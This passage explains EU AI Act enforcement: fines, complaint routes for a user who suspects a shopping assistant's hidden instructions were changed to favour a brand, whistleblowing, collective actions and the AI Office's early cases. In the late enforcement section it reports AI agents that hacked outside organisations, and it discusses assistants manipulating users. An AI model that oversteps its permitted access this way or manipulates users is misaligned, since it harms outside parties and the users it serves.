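The firm with €2 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €60 million for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI. If its hidden instructions breached the ban on manipulation, the limit would be 7% of turnover, or €140 million. Giving an authority misleading information about the instructions could cost it up to 1%, or €20 million. The actual fine depends on factors such as how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

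If the firm refuses to supply information that the AI Office has ordered by decision, the Office can also impose a penalty for each day of delay. Article 75c caps this at "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day, which is ambiguous. PPC Land reads it as 5% of average daily turnover:

0.05 × (€2 billion ÷ 365) ≈ €274,000 a day

The words could also mean 5% of *annual* turnover, or €100 million a day. A single day's penalty would then exceed the €60 million maximum fine for the underlying breach of Article 50, so the lower figure of €274,000 a day is much more plausible. At that rate, the penalties would take about 219 days to reach €60 million.

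The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for any breach of the Act that has no higher limit, including a refusal to explain a decision as Article 86 requires. For other companies, national law determines the fine for such a refusal, because Article 99 sets no EU-wide maximum for it.

The Office has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, this period starts when the breach ends. Draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) would let any of six investigative steps restart the period, up to a total of ten years. The Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of 2026.

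### A complaint from a user

Suppose D asked the assistant about boots in February and again in March, and only the March answer pushed C's own brand, so D suspects someone has changed the instructions. Anyone with "grounds to consider" that there has been an infringement may complain under Article 85 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*). D does not have to prove the infringement or show a personal loss. A consumer organisation could also complain (Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*).

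However, the Act does not prohibit a change of instructions as such, so D has to allege something that it does prohibit:

| What D could allege | Evidence D might have | Evidence D would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody told D that the assistant was an AI | Screenshots of the whole conversation | Little, unless the notice was elsewhere on the page |
| The answer had no machine-readable mark | A negative result from B's detector | Whether B never added the mark or the detector missed it |
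| The assistant manipulated D into a harmful decision | The conversation, the receipt and proof of the loss | The instructions, their purpose and what the assistant would have recommended without them |
| Someone changed the instructions | Two different answers to the same question | Whether the instructions, the model or chance caused the difference, and which rule the change broke |

The first allegation is the easiest to support but has the least to do with D's suspicion. D could still describe the two answers in the complaint, and the authority might then ask B for the old and new instructions while it checks the notice.

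D should send this complaint to a national authority because B built the assistant on another company's model, which D may not know. If D had used A's own chatbot, the complaint would go to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*. The form requires D's name and contact details, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description. D can write in any official EU language and attach screenshots.

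D would receive a reference number, and the AI Office commits to telling complainants if their case is outside its remit. If D agrees, the Office may forward the complaint to a national authority.

Neither Article 85 nor the complaint page gives D a right to a decision or to be told the outcome. Authorities must take complaints into account in their surveillance work, but need not investigate each one. The four-month deadline applies to requests from national authorities, not to requests from users. A data protection authority, by contrast, must tell a complainant about progress or the outcome within three months, and the complainant can go to court if it does not.

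The Office treats complaints as confidential, but the company may still learn who complained, because it has a right to see the case file. The draft rules would let only the company's outside advisers see the file.

An employee who has seen the instructions could provide much better evidence than D. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to people who work with companies that the Office supervises. They can submit documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An engineer at A could use it to report A's chatbot. C's web manager would normally need a national reporting channel, because C is under national supervision.

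B can complain to the European Commission through a separate channel if A replaces the model without updating its documentation. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for firms that build on a model and suspect its maker of breaking the rules for such models, so D cannot use it.

### Complaints under other laws and collective actions

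D may have a better case under consumer law, which prohibits misleading answers whatever caused them. D can seek compensation from C or complain to a consumer authority, which can require C to provide evidence for what the assistant said. If B refuses to give D a copy of the rewritten question, D can complain to the data protection authority. The Commission's AI Act form does not cover either complaint.

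A rejected job applicant can contact a national equality body. Under Article 77, as amended by the Omnibus, that body can obtain documentation kept under the AI Act through the market surveillance authority if it needs the documents for its work. It could therefore examine a CV-screening tool's technical file, which the applicant has no right to see. However, vendors only have to keep that file from December 2027 onward.

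Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions under Directive (EU) 2020/1828. Article 110 of the AI Act, which has applied since 27 July 2026, adds the Act to the laws that approved organisations can enforce in this way. These organisations can ask a court to stop a practice and to order compensation. An organisation might sue on behalf of 50,000 shoppers over €20 each, an amount few of them would sue over alone.

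A collective action could also make evidence easier to obtain. Once the organisation has presented the evidence reasonably available to it, the court can order the company to disclose more, subject to rules on confidentiality and proportionality. This may be the most promising way for anyone other than a public authority to obtain hidden instructions. It requires an organisation willing to pay for the case, and it probably does not help job applicants, because the Directive protects consumers.

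### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office does not appear to have announced any investigation, fine or other decision under Article 50 by early December 2026. Article 50 had then applied for only four months, a short time for a case that requires evidence, preliminary findings and a reply from the company. But the Office's known enforcement steps have all concerned the makers of general-purpose models, over whom it has separate powers.

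The Commission sent these companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the EU was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), specifies that the Office had sent the companies information requests after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

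The Commission has since asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there were and where they affected the EU. Uuk also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure model evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

National authorities have been slower to start. Only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The deadline was August 2025. More have probably done so since, but in August 2026 the European Commission still emphasised in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement depends on member states designating authorities and giving them enough resources. National authorities must send their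 requests to the AI Office through these contact points, so a country without one would have trouble referring a case.

There may also be national cases under Article 50 that have received little publicity. The Act requires the AI Office to publish its decisions but does not appear to require the same of national authorities.

The AI Office has limited staff. Before its enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure. The Office also has security incidents at leading AI companies to examine, so it is unlikely to prioritize one user's suspicion about a chatbot's instructions.
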